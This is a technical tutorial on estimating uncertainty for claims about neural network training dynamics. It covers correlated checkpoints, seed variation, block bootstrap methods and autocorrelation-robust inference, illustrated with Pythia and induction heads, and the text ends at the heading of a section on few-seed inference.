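# Uncertainty Estimates for Claims About Training Dynamics from Correlated Checkpoints and Few Seeds

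## Checkpoints, seeds and the two questions a claim can ask

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, over many small steps. Researchers often save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, which they can later use to study when the model acquired a grammatical rule, a capability or some internal mechanism. The result is usually a curve over training steps with a bend or a jump in it, and a claim that something emerged around a certain step. An uncertainty estimate, most often an error bar, should show how far off that claim might be. Good estimates are hard to get because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network and training is so expensive that few people do it more than once or twice.

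Training is partly random. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices, mainly the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. A run is one complete training from one seed, including all its checkpoints. The recipe is everything that stays the same when the seed changes: the architecture, data, optimizer and schedule.

Much of the public work on training dynamics uses Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models. They cover step 0 (the untrained network), steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so from step 1,000 onwards, consecutive checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

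The original release has one run per model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine more at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. They kept the hyperparameters, code and data the same and changed the seeds that determine the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed not only changes the order of the data but also yields sequences that no other run contains.

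### Turning a network into a number

A model with a hundred million weights has too many to plot over time, so researchers plot a metric computed at each checkpoint. The values of one metric across the checkpoints of one run form a trajectory. One example involves attention heads, the components of a language model that, at each token, distribute attention over that token and the ones before it.

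An induction head is an attention head that attends to the token right after an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Its prefix-matching score is the average share of attention it gives to that token on a repeated sequence of random tokens.

Take the sequence *plum desk seven fog plum desk seven fog*. At the second *plum*, a perfect induction head puts all its attention on the first *desk*. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the score for a random sequence of $n$ tokens, given twice in a row, as

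$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha(x_i,\;x_{i-n+1}),$$

where $\alpha(x_i, x_j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. The score runs from 0 to 1. They set $n$ to 50 where the model's context allows it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, where the score originated, used 25 random tokens repeated four times and averaged over ten such examples. Neither choice is wrong, but both make the score an estimate: ten other random examples would give a slightly different value for the same weights.

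Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At Pythia's batch size, that is about steps 1,200 to 2,400. If a Pythia model followed the same timetable, only one of its 154 checkpoints, the one at step 2,000, would fall in that range.

### This run, or this recipe

If a model's score climbs from near zero to 0.5 between two checkpoints, we could claim that this run changed, or that the recipe produces the change, so that anyone who trained the model again from a new seed should expect to see it. A single run can test only the first claim. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction between a model "artifact" and the "procedure" that created it.

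Their own data show why this matters. They trained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds and measured how strongly each copy's handling of pronouns tracked the gender balance of occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pre-training seed. Some of that spread came from a small classifier they trained on top of each copy, though they attribute a large part to pre-training itself. A researcher with only one copy could have correctly reported either a mild or a severe bias in it, depending on which copy it was.

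The distinction is easy to miss when a study covers many models, because agreement among them can look like replication. Biderman and colleagues report that after step 65,000, Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more begin to show a correlation between accuracy on a task and how often the task's terms occur in the training data. Every Pythia model received the same data in the same order. If some peculiarity of the data around that step caused the correlation, all the large models would show it together, and a model trained on reshuffled data might not. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the design can't exclude it. Olsson and colleagues' study has the same limitation, because their models shared one data order within each dataset.

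Runs of one recipe are sometimes so alike that one is enough. Aoyama and colleagues began with one seed per configuration, then added two more seeds for six combinations of batch size and context length, and the emergence points came out close together. Van der Wal and colleagues also found the dynamics of their runs largely consistent, with a few outliers. Both groups learned this by repeating the training. Anyone who generalizes from a single run has to assume how much runs differ, and can't check that assumption from that run alone.

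In a fictitious experiment, a team trains a small language model from five seeds and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 20,000. At each checkpoint, they record the highest prefix-matching score of any head. They also set a criterion in advance for the presence of an induction head. A run's emergence time is the first checkpoint that meets this criterion.

| Run | Rise in score from step 2,000 to step 10,000 | Criterion first met at step |
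|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 0.05 | never |

The average rise is 0.392. A team that had trained only run 4 would report a large change at step 7,000. With only run 5, they would report that the recipe hardly produces induction heads, at least within 20,000 steps. Each report would describe its own run correctly but be a poor guide to the other four.

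### Where the variation comes from

Part of the variation in a metric comes from the finite set of evaluation examples. For benchmarks where a model generates answers, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits this part further. If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is the score on question $x$ when $\epsilon$ stands for the randomness in sampling the answer, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

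The first term is the variance from which questions were drawn, and the second is the variance from the model answering the same question differently on different tries. More tries per question reduce only the second term. The prefix-matching score involves no sampling of answers, so for a given set of weights its variance comes only from the draw of random sequences.

Metrics also fluctuate along a run, even late in training when little seems to be changing. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, varied over a range of 1.7% across the last 30 checkpoints. A researcher who happened to pick the worst of those checkpoints as "before" and the best as "after" could mistake this fluctuation for a small improvement.

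And then there are differences between seeds. Putting the pieces together, the metric $Y$ for seed $s$ at step $t$ is

$$Y_s(t) = \mu(t) + b_s(t) + u_s(t) + e_s(t).$$

Here $\mu(t)$ is the recipe's mean curve, the average over all the seeds one might have used. The seed deviation $b_s(t)$ is the gap between that curve and the smooth course of this run. It can change over training. For example, a run that makes the transition late sits far below the mean during the transition and may catch up afterwards. The within-run fluctuation $u_s(t)$ is how the run fluctuates around its smooth course from checkpoint to checkpoint, and $e_s(t)$ is measurement error, the part that would change if someone evaluated the same weights on other examples.

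The sources of uncertainty depend on the claim. If someone says only that the weights saved at step 10,000 score higher than the weights saved at step 2,000, the only source is measurement error. If they mean that the run moved to a new level, beyond its ordinary wobble, they also have to account for $u_s$. Using the same random sequences at both checkpoints helps in either case, since errors common to the two measurements cancel in the difference. A claim about the recipe is a claim about $\mu$, and all three other terms add uncertainty to it.

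The terms $e_s$, $u_s$ and $b_s$ also require different remedies. More evaluation examples shrink $e_s$. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces $u_s$, but by less if the neighbours resemble each other. Only additional seeds can average out $b_s$. With one run, the data contain $\mu$ and $b_1$ only as a sum, so one could add any curve to $\mu$ and subtract it from $b_1$ without changing the fit. No statistical method can separate them without outside information.

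The variation among checkpoints of a single run might supply that outside information, and Heineman and colleagues offer some support for this. They trained ten models that differed only in initial weights and ten that differed only in data order, and compared the resulting spread with the relative standard deviation of a single run's final checkpoints. Across benchmarks, both kinds of seed noise tracked the single-run measure closely, with $R^2$ of 0.82 for initialization and 0.86 for data order. This supports their use of the measure to tell noisy benchmarks from quiet ones without training extra runs. It doesn't provide an error bar for the recipe, because a high $R^2$ shows only that benchmarks with more of one noise have more of the other, and it would be just as high if seed noise were five times as large throughout. A measure taken from the end of training may also be unreliable in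 the middle of a transition, where runs can differ in timing as well as in level.

### Intervals, the bootstrap and stationarity

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from data by a procedure that would capture the true value 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the range contains the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that coverage applies to a long sequence of intervals computed from valid models, not to any single interval. If the statistical model is wrong, for instance because it treats correlated checkpoints as independent, a nominal 95% interval can miss the true value far more than 5% of the time.

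The definition doesn't specify what "repeating the study" involves. For one of the two questions, it means keeping the trained weights and drawing new evaluation examples, and for the other it means training again from new seeds. People call the result a 95% interval in both cases, but the two intervals can differ a lot in width.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), describes this problem. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the usual error bar was plus or minus 3.4 percentage points, which covers only the uncertainty from which items were sampled. When the researchers changed only the seed, they found that training variance was roughly twice as large. They concluded that they had been reporting "differences finer than our ruler could resolve".

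The bootstrap is a way of getting at such variation without a formula for it. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, sets it out in three steps, which are easy to follow with the five rises from the fictitious experiment:

1. Treat the sample as if it were the whole population, so that 0.42, 0.51, 0.38, 0.60 and 0.05 each have probability one fifth.
2. Draw five values from it with replacement. One draw might be 0.51, 0.05, 0.51, 0.38 and 0.42.
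3. Recompute the statistic, here the mean, which for that draw is 0.374.

Repeating the last two steps a few thousand times gives a few thousand means, and their spread approximates how much the mean would vary if the team trained five new runs. This approximation can be poor when the sample is small. In one of Efron's simulations, the bootstrap estimated the typical error of a sample median from 13 independent observations per trial. Over 200 trials, its estimates averaged 1.01 against a true value of 0.95 (on a scaled measure), but their standard deviation was about 0.31, so any one estimate could be well off. Five runs are an even smaller sample. The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues resamples seeds and test examples together, but its information about seeds still comes only from the available runs.

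Efron's method also assumes a random sample of independent observations. Runs from separately drawn seeds satisfy this reasonably well, but the 20 checkpoints of one run don't, because each is trained from the one before it. Drawing the checkpoints one at a time with replacement also loses the order in which training produced them.

Methods for correlated series usually assume stationarity instead of independence. A series is stationary if its mean and variance are constant and the correlation between two values depends only on how far apart they are. Different stretches of one long stationary series can stand in for repetitions of it. A trajectory going through a transition is not stationary because its mean is changing, and that change is what the researcher wants to measure. The flat stretch after a transition may be close to stationary.

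Even on a plateau, stationarity helps only with the question about the run. If each run settles at its own level, the average along a long plateau converges to that run's level, not to the average over runs. Saving a checkpoint every ten steps instead of every thousand would let the team estimate run 5's level very precisely, but they would learn nothing more about how often the recipe produces a run like it.

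## Serial dependence within one run and the block bootstrap

Once a metric only fluctuates around a plateau, its average over the plateau estimates the level at which that run has settled. The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$, assumes independent values. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are correlated, so this standard error can be several times too small.

### The effective number of observations

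Let $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ be the metric at $n$ evenly spaced checkpoints on a plateau with mean $\mu$. The autocovariance at lag $k$, $R(k)=\mathrm{E}[(Y_t-\mu)(Y_{t+k}-\mu)]$, measures how strongly values $k$ checkpoints apart move together, and $R(0)$ is the ordinary variance. The variance of the average $\bar Y$ collects one such term for every pair of checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac1n\Big[R(0)+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)R(k)\Big].$$

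As $n$ grows, the bracket approaches the long-run variance, $\Omega=R(0)+2\sum_{k\ge1}R(k)$. For independent values, $\Omega$ is just $R(0)$.

The simplest model of serial dependence is the first-order autoregression, in which each deviation from the mean is $\rho$ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. The autocovariances then fade geometrically, $R(k)=R(0)\rho^k$, and summing the series gives

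$$\Omega=R(0)\Big(1+\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho}\Big)=R(0)\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The effective number of observations is the number of independent values that would give the same precision. Setting $R(0)/n_{\text{eff}}$ equal to $\Omega/n$ yields

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

Pythia has 143 evenly spaced checkpoints. If a metric had no trend across them and $\rho=0.9$, they would be equivalent to $143/19$, or about 7.5, independent values. (Keeping the factors $1-k/n$ gives 8.1.) The correct standard error would be $\sqrt{19}\approx4.4$ times the usual one, and a nominal 95% interval from the usual formula would contain the run's true level only about 35% of the time.

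Saving checkpoints more often barely helps. If the correlation between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart is 0.9 and decays geometrically with distance, the correlation at 100 steps is about 0.99. Saving every 100 steps then gives 1,430 checkpoints over the same stretch of training, but they are still equivalent to only 7.5 independent ones. Saving every 5,000 steps gives 28 checkpoints, equivalent to 7.2 independent ones. The effective number of checkpoints depends mainly on how long the plateau lasts relative to a fluctuation.

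Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes an extreme version of the mistake, in which a student simulates a million network packets in one run and sets $n=10^6$. Krishnamachari counts that run as one experimental unit and would resample whole runs, which is right for a claim about the recipe. The effective number of observations concerns the narrower question of how well we know this one run's level.

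In practice $\rho$ must be estimated, and estimates from short series tend to be too low by roughly $(1+3\rho)/n$. With 143 checkpoints and a true value of 0.9, the typical estimate is about 0.87, which raises the calculated number of effective observations from 7.5 to 9.6. Correcting for autocorrelation with an estimated $\rho$ therefore still tends to understate the uncertainty.

### Resampling blocks

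Efron's bootstrap draws values one at a time, which destroys the serial dependence. The moving block bootstrap, which Künsch introduced in 1989, draws contiguous stretches instead. With 143 checkpoints and blocks of length $\ell=20$, it works like this:

1. List all $n-\ell+1=124$ overlapping stretches of 20 successive checkpoints.
2. Draw about $n/\ell$ of them at random with replacement, here seven, and join them end to end.
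3. Compute the statistic, such as the mean, on the joined series.
4. Repeat the drawing a few thousand times and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

Inside each block the values keep their original order and correlation. Only at the six seams does the new series jump between unrelated values.

Checkpoints near the ends of the plateau appear in fewer blocks than those in the middle, so Lee and Lai (2008), in *Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, measure each resampled mean against the average over all possible resamples rather than the original sample mean. The circular bootstrap removes the imbalance by joining the last checkpoint to the first, so that every checkpoint belongs to exactly $\ell$ blocks.

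The stationary bootstrap (Politis and Romano, 1994) uses blocks of random length. It starts at a random checkpoint. At each following position, it jumps to a new random checkpoint with probability $1/\ell$ and otherwise takes the next one in sequence. Blocks have an average length of $\ell$, and the resampled series is stationary, unlike those from the fixed-length methods.

*A Note on the Stationary Bootstrap's Variance* (Nordman, 2009) showed that, in large samples, the stationary bootstrap's variance estimate has the same variance as one from fixed, non-overlapping blocks. The circular and moving block bootstraps give estimates with two thirds of that variance at the same block length. Statisticians had long thought that the stationary bootstrap's random block lengths made it much noisier, because of an error in the earlier theory.

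### How block length affects the error bar

The joined series consists of $n/\ell$ independently drawn blocks, so the bootstrap variance of its mean is the variance of one block mean divided by $n/\ell$. We can work out what that comes to on average. Applying the variance formula above to a block of $\ell$ checkpoints and multiplying by $\ell$ gives the value that the bootstrap puts in place of the long-run variance:

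$$\Omega_\ell=R(0)+2\sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\Big(1-\frac k\ell\Big)R(k).$$

Correlations at lags of $\ell$ or more drop out completely, and shorter ones get too little weight. In the autoregression the sum has a closed form,

$$\frac{\Omega_\ell}{R(0)}=\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}-\frac{2\rho\,(1-\rho^\ell)}{\ell(1-\rho)^2}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$ and $\ell=5$, which is about the cube root of 143, the right side is $19-14.7=4.3$ instead of 19, so the standard error is $\sqrt{4.3/19}$, or 47%, of its correct value. With $\ell=20$, the right side is 11.1 and the standard error is 76% of its correct value.

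| Block length | Blocks that fit into 143 checkpoints | Standard error, share of the right size | Approximate coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary bootstrap) | 143 | 23% | 35% |
| 5 | 28.6 | 47% | 65% |
| 20 | 7.2 | 76% | 87% |
| 27 | 5.3 | 82% | 89% |
| 50 | 2.9 | 90% | 92% |

These figures are slightly too high. The bootstrap measures how block means vary around the sample's own average, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. Correcting for this lowers the figures to about 45% for blocks of 5 and 70% for blocks of 20. The coverage column also leaves out the random error in the estimated variance, an error that grows with block length. Fewer than three blocks of 50 fit into the series, so the estimate at that length depends heavily on the particular values in those few blocks.

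There is a standard rule for balancing the two errors. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, start from the result that the squared bias of the variance estimate is about $G^2/\ell^2$, where $G=\sum_k|k|R(k)$ over positive and negative lags, while its variance is about $D\ell/n$. Minimizing the sum gives

$$\ell_{\text{opt}}=\Big(\frac{2G^2}{D}\Big)^{1/3}n^{1/3},$$

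with $D=\tfrac43\Omega^2$ for the circular and moving block bootstraps. To estimate $G$ and $\Omega$, they look for the lag $\hat m$ after which the sample autocorrelations are negligible. They then sum the autocovariances up to lag $2\hat m$, with full weight up to $\hat m$ and a linear decline to zero after that.

For an autoregression with $\rho=0.9$ and $n=143$, the formula gives a block length of 27. Taking just the cube root of $n$ omits the first factor, which is about 5 here.

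For the stationary bootstrap, the paper's value of $D$ relied on the theory that Nordman corrected. *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"* (Patton, Politis and White, 2009) gives the right value, $2\Omega^2$, and the optimum in this example is then about 23. Software from before the correction may still use the old constant. Stashevsky's *Package 'blocklength'*, for R, includes the corrected rule.

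Even with well-chosen blocks, the error bars remain too short. Patton and colleagues simulated autoregressions with $\rho=0.7$ and 200 observations, and the rule selected circular blocks averaging 90% of the optimal length. The long-run variance was still underestimated, at 8.2 on average when the true value was 11.1, which makes the standard error about 14% too small. With 800 observations, the average estimate rose to 9.5. Lee and Lai show that the coverage error of a basic block bootstrap interval shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$, mainly because of this bias, so halving the coverage error takes eight times as many checkpoints.

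They also propose correcting the original interval with a second bootstrap, which draws half-length blocks from within the blocks of the first to measure how much the shorter blocks reduce the variance. The coverage error then shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$. Their simulations used series of 500 and 1,000 observations with mild dependence, such as an autoregression with $\rho=0.3$, and a plateau of a few dozen checkpoints is a much harder case.

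*Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap* (2014) showed that the selection rule converges to the optimal block length as fast as any rule of its type can, but that rate is only $n^{-1/3}$. In *Generalised block bootstrap and its use in meteorology*, Varga and Zempléni (2016) found that the rule chose blocks too long to make meteorological sense for daily temperature data. They instead fitted an autoregression and picked the block length whose bootstrap variance matched the fitted model's. Someone with 50 checkpoints could do the same, ideally after correcting the fitted coefficient for its downward bias. Results for several block lengths are also worth reporting, because if the standard error is still rising at the longest one, the plateau is too short for this method.

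### Critical values that allow for a poor variance estimate

Another approach estimates the long-run variance directly, without resampling. The Newey–West standard error, the usual choice in econometrics, uses a sum of sample autocovariances with weights that decline linearly to zero at a chosen lag. It is nearly equivalent to the moving block estimate and has the same bias. Researchers usually then multiply it by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval, as if the standard error were known exactly.

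Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) developed fixed-b theory, in which the cutoff lag is a fixed proportion $b$ of the sample size. The variance estimate then stays random however long the series becomes, and the critical value is adjusted for this randomness. We can therefore use a much longer cutoff, which reduces the bias, and account for the extra noise with a multiplier above 1.96.

Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, turned this into recommendations. One is to keep Newey–West but raise the cutoff from the textbook $0.75\,n^{1/3}$ to $1.3\,n^{1/2}$. With 200 observations, that means 19 lags instead of 5. The other is easier to use because its critical values come from the ordinary $t$ distribution. It compares the plateau with $\nu$ slow cosine waves and averages the squared results:

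$$\hat\Omega=\frac1\nu\sum_{j=1}^{\nu}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(Y_t-\bar Y)\cos\Big(\pi j\,\frac{t-1/2}{n}\Big)\Big]^2.$$

The interval is $\bar Y\pm t_\nu\sqrt{\hat\Omega/n}$, where $t_\nu$ is the critical value with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. They recommend $\nu=0.4\,n^{2/3}$, rounded down.

In their simulations of a regression coefficient with 200 observations, nominal 95% intervals had the following coverage (100% minus the rate of false rejections):

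| Method | $\rho=0.3$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook Newey–West, multiplier 1.96 | 91.2% | 88.6% | 82.0% |
| Newey–West, longer cutoff, fixed-b critical value | 93.3% | 92.1% | 89.2% |
| Cosine estimate, $t$ critical value | 93.8% | 92.9% | 90.3% |

Estimating a plain mean, as on a plateau, is easier. At $\rho=0.7$, the textbook method falsely rejects nearly 14% of the time, while the paper's theory gives a rate of about 6.4% for the cosine method.

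Lazarus and colleagues designed these rules for persistence up to $\rho=0.7$, at which 200 observations are equivalent to about 35 independent ones. Our 143 checkpoints are equivalent to 7.5. For them, the rule gives $\nu=10$ cosine waves, and by a rough calculation the standard error averages 70% of the right size and coverage is near 85%. The standard error is too small because the faster waves complete several cycles within the plateau and miss much of the slow fluctuation. With four waves, the standard error is almost 90% of the right size, the multiplier rises from 2.23 to 2.78, and coverage is about 93%. The wider interval is the better choice for a plateau with such persistent fluctuations.

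### Comparing two plateaus

A claim that a run moved to a new level is based on comparing its average before and after the supposed move. Hounyo and Kim (2026), in *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence*, simulated this comparison for two stretches with the same true mean, so every detected difference was a false positive. They used both the classical $t$-test and a test based on sine and cosine waves, similar to the cosine method above. The table orders some of their results by the effective number of observations, calculated from the formula above.

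| Points per side | $\rho$ | Effective observations per side | False positives, classical test | False positives, robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 78% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 79% | 16% |
| 30 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 54% | 11% |
| 200 | 0.95 | 5.1 | 77% | 9% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 53% | 7% |
| 400 | 0.95 | 10.3 | 76% | 5% |

The intended rate was 5%. The classical test doesn't improve with more data, since its standard error stays too small by the same factor. The robust test improves roughly in line with the effective number of observations, and comes close to the intended rate once each side has five or more. Before comparing plateaus, one can therefore estimate $\rho$ and calculate the effective number of observations on each side. If it is only two or three, none of these tests is trustworthy.

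Hounyo and Kim also tried a method by Ibragimov and Müller, which cuts each side into a few long blocks and runs a $t$-test on the block means. With six blocks per side, 50 points and $\rho=0.8$, its false positive rate was 8%. With ten blocks the rate rose to 18%, because blocks of five points are too short to be nearly independent.

The correction can change whether a difference is statistically significant. A classical test for a difference in average US inflation before and after September 2008 gave a p-value that rounds to 0.000, while the robust test gave 0.36.

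The test assumes that the two stretches of the training run are independent, so it is safer to leave a gap between them. It also assumes that the researcher knew the dividing step beforehand. Someone who picks it after looking at the curve needs the methods for unknown break dates, which a later section covers.

### Why training breaks the assumptions

The methods so far require a stationary series, but most of a training run is not stationary because metrics trend as the model learns. Suppose a metric rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 143 checkpoints, with no noise. A moving block bootstrap with blocks of 27 checkpoints gives its average a standard error of about 0.10, although nothing about the curve is random. The error bar is too long because the bootstrap treats low early blocks and high late blocks as draws from one population, and joins them into sawtooth curves that no run would produce.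 A trend also makes distant checkpoints look correlated, which increases the block lengths that automatic methods choose.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, causes another problem because most schedules change it during training. A single weight near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss shows what happens. Let $w_t$ be its distance from the minimum, $h$ the curvature, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\xi_t$ independent gradient noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

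$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,(h w_t+\xi_t)=(1-\eta h)\,w_t-\eta\,\xi_t.$$

This is a first-order autoregression with $\rho=1-\eta h$. For small $\eta$, its variance is about $\eta\sigma^2/(2h)$, while its long-run variance is $\sigma^2/h^2$, which doesn't depend on the learning rate. If the learning rate falls tenfold, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of about three, but each fluctuation lasts ten times as many steps. An average over the same number of steps is therefore no more precise, provided that the averaging window is much longer than a fluctuation. Real networks are more complicated than this one-weight bowl, but the example shows why a block length chosen late in training can be wrong for the beginning.

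Uneven spacing causes a similar problem. Pythia's early checkpoints are saved at steps that double from 1 to 512, while later ones are 1,000 steps apart. If the correlation between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart is 0.9 and decays geometrically with distance, it is 0.97 between steps 256 and 512 and 0.9999 between steps 1 and 2. A block of five neighbouring checkpoints spans 15 steps at the start of training and 4,000 later on. The simplest solution is to apply block methods only to evenly spaced checkpoints. Plotting against the logarithm of the step makes the early checkpoints look evenly spaced but doesn't change their correlations.

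### Resampling around a fitted curve

To keep the trend out of the resampling, we can fit a smooth curve to the trajectory, resample only the residuals, add them back to the curve and fit again. The spread of the refitted curves gives an error band. Analysts often add the residuals to a somewhat smoother curve than the one they report, so that the band also reflects how smoothing tends to flatten bends.

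Resampling residuals understates the uncertainty when the fitted curve smooths the trajectory too little. On a flat trajectory with $\rho=0.9$, for example, a centred moving average of 11 checkpoints follows the slow fluctuations so closely that the residuals have only 43% of the true standard deviation. Positive and negative residuals also nearly cancel over any long stretch, so their long-run variance is close to zero, and no resampling scheme can recover the missing variation.

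Heavier smoothing avoids this on a plateau, but it rounds off a sharp transition and leaves a run of large residuals there. A block bootstrap then spreads those residuals over the whole training run, including periods when the metric was stable. An analyst can't tell from a single training run whether a slow movement was learning or fluctuation, so they should state the amount of smoothing and show how the band changes with it.

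Resampling the residuals in blocks keeps the bias described above. The sieve bootstrap replaces the blocks with a model:

1. Fit an autoregression to the residuals, allowing more lags for longer series.
2. Take the part of each residual that the autoregression doesn't predict.
3. Draw from these unpredicted parts one at a time, with replacement.
4. Feed the draws through the fitted autoregression to generate a new residual series.

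The new series has no seams between blocks, and the method suits short plateaus with simple dependence. Lee and Lai list it among the methods that are more accurate than blocks but require stricter assumptions, in this case that the series is a linear process. Bias in the estimated coefficient still affects the standard error. In our example, an estimate of 0.87 instead of 0.9 gives a standard error about 80% of the right size, similar to the result from well-chosen blocks. Adding $(1+3\hat\rho)/n$ to the estimated coefficient removes most of that error. The sieve also assumes that the noise is equally strong throughout, which is unlikely while the learning rate is changing.

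The dependent wild bootstrap, which Shao introduced in 2010, leaves every residual at its own step. It multiplies the residuals by random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 that change gradually from one checkpoint to the next. If the residuals are noisier early in training than late, they therefore remain so after resampling. The correlation between two multipliers can depend on the number of training steps between them, so the method can also handle unevenly spaced checkpoints.

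It doesn't avoid the choice of block length, however. With multipliers whose correlation declines linearly to zero over 20 checkpoints, the implied long-run variance is the same as with blocks of 20, so at $\rho=0.9$ the standard error is again 76% of its correct value. Hounyo and Kim build the multipliers from sine and cosine waves and apply their robust test to each resample, so that the critical values account for the noise in the variance estimate. In the two-plateau simulations with 50 points per side, this method's false positive rate was 7% at $\rho=0.8$ and 30% at $\rho=0.95$, nearly the same as without a bootstrap.

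Whichever method produces the band, its width depends on whether it should hold at one step or at all of them. A band calculated separately at each checkpoint contains the curve at any given step 95% of the time. At 20 steps far enough apart to be nearly independent, it contains the curve at all of them only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the time. A claim about the shape of the whole curve, such as that the metric never fell, needs a simultaneous band. To calculate one, we can record the largest deviation of each resampled curve from the curve that generated it, in standard errors, and use the 95th percentile of these maxima in place of 1.96. This percentile would be about 3.0 for 20 independent points. If the standard errors are too small, the simultaneous band is too narrow as well.

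### Long-range dependence and quantiles

Block methods can fail even on a stationary plateau. In a series with long-range dependence, correlations at lag $k$ decay slowly, like $k^{-D}$ with $D$ between 0 and 1, so their sum is infinite and there is no finite long-run variance to estimate. *Block bootstrap for the empirical process of long-range dependent data* (Tewes, 2018) reports Lahiri's result that the block bootstrap distribution of a mean always approaches a normal distribution. The method is therefore valid only if the mean's true distribution does too, which it may not under long-range dependence. Tewes proved a similar result for the whole distribution of the observed values.

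Even where the true distribution is normal, the bootstrap needs rescaling, because drawing blocks independently removes the correlation between them. Suppose the typical size of a sum of $n$ deviations grows as $n^H$, with $H=1/2$ for ordinary short-range dependence. With blocks of length $\ell$, the unscaled standard error is then about $(\ell/n)^{H-1/2}$ times the correct value, which is 61% for $H=0.8$ and blocks of 27 out of 143 checkpoints. A few dozen checkpoints are too few to distinguish long-range dependence from an autoregression with $\rho$ near 1 or from a slight remaining trend.

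Medians and other quantiles need an additional condition. Sharipov and Wendler (2012), in *Normal Limits, Nonnormal Limits, and the Bootstrap for Quantiles of Dependent Data*, showed that the block bootstrap works if the distribution function has a positive, finite slope at the quantile, and that it can fail otherwise. A metric that flips between a low and a high level, with almost no values in between, could violate this condition at its median, so the mean would be safer there.

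### Random scaling

Stochastic gradient descent updates weights with gradients from random batches of data. Lee, Liao, Seo and Shin developed a method called random scaling that gives a confidence interval from a single path of this algorithm. The target is the parameter value $\theta^*$ that minimizes the expected loss, and the estimate is the average $\bar\theta$ of all $n$ values along the path. The variance of $\bar\theta$ depends on the curvature of the loss and the gradient noise, both of which are expensive to estimate. Random scaling avoids this by using cumulative sums of the deviations, written here for one parameter:

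$$\hat V=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{s}(\theta_i-\bar\theta)\Big)^2.$$

$\hat V$ is proportional to the true variance, even though it never converges to it, so the unknown variance cancels in the ratio $\sqrt n(\bar\theta-\theta^*)/\sqrt{\hat V}$. That ratio has a known distribution, which gives the 95% interval $\bar\theta\pm6.747\sqrt{\hat V/n}$. The multiplier is large partly because $\hat V$ averages only a sixth of the true variance.

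This is the fixed-b idea with the cutoff set to the length of the whole series. It requires no choice of block length, and a program can update the sums as training proceeds. However, it is less precise. Lazarus and colleagues found that a test with such a cutoff loses up to 23 percentage points of power (the chance of detecting a real difference) compared with one based on the true variance. The textbook test loses only 3 points but produces many more false positives.

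The guarantee requires conditions that suit problems such as linear or logistic regression. The loss must be convex with a single minimum, each step must use fresh independent data, the learning rate must decline at an appropriate rate, and the path must be long enough for the starting point not to matter. Every seed then leads to the same $\theta^*$, and the seed deviation $b_s$ fades as training continues, so a single path is enough.

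A given weight in a neural network has no common value to approach across runs, because two seeds can lead to different weights that work about equally well, and an induction head may form in one place in the first run and in another in the second. A representation that is still forming is also far from convergence, and its average over the transition doesn't estimate any final value. For the noiseless climb from 0 to 1, the formula gives an interval of $0.5\pm0.62$, and more checkpoints wouldn't narrow it. On a plateau, the formula can give a usable but wide interval for the level of that one run.

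## Inference from a handful of seeds

A claim about a training recipe needs several runs. If the seeds are separate random draws, the runs are independent, however strongly the checkpoints within each run are correlated. We can then treat each run as one observation and ignore the dependence within it. Five runs give only five observations, whether each has 20 checkpoints or 2,000, and the ordinary bootstrap works poorly with so small a sample.

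### Runs as observations
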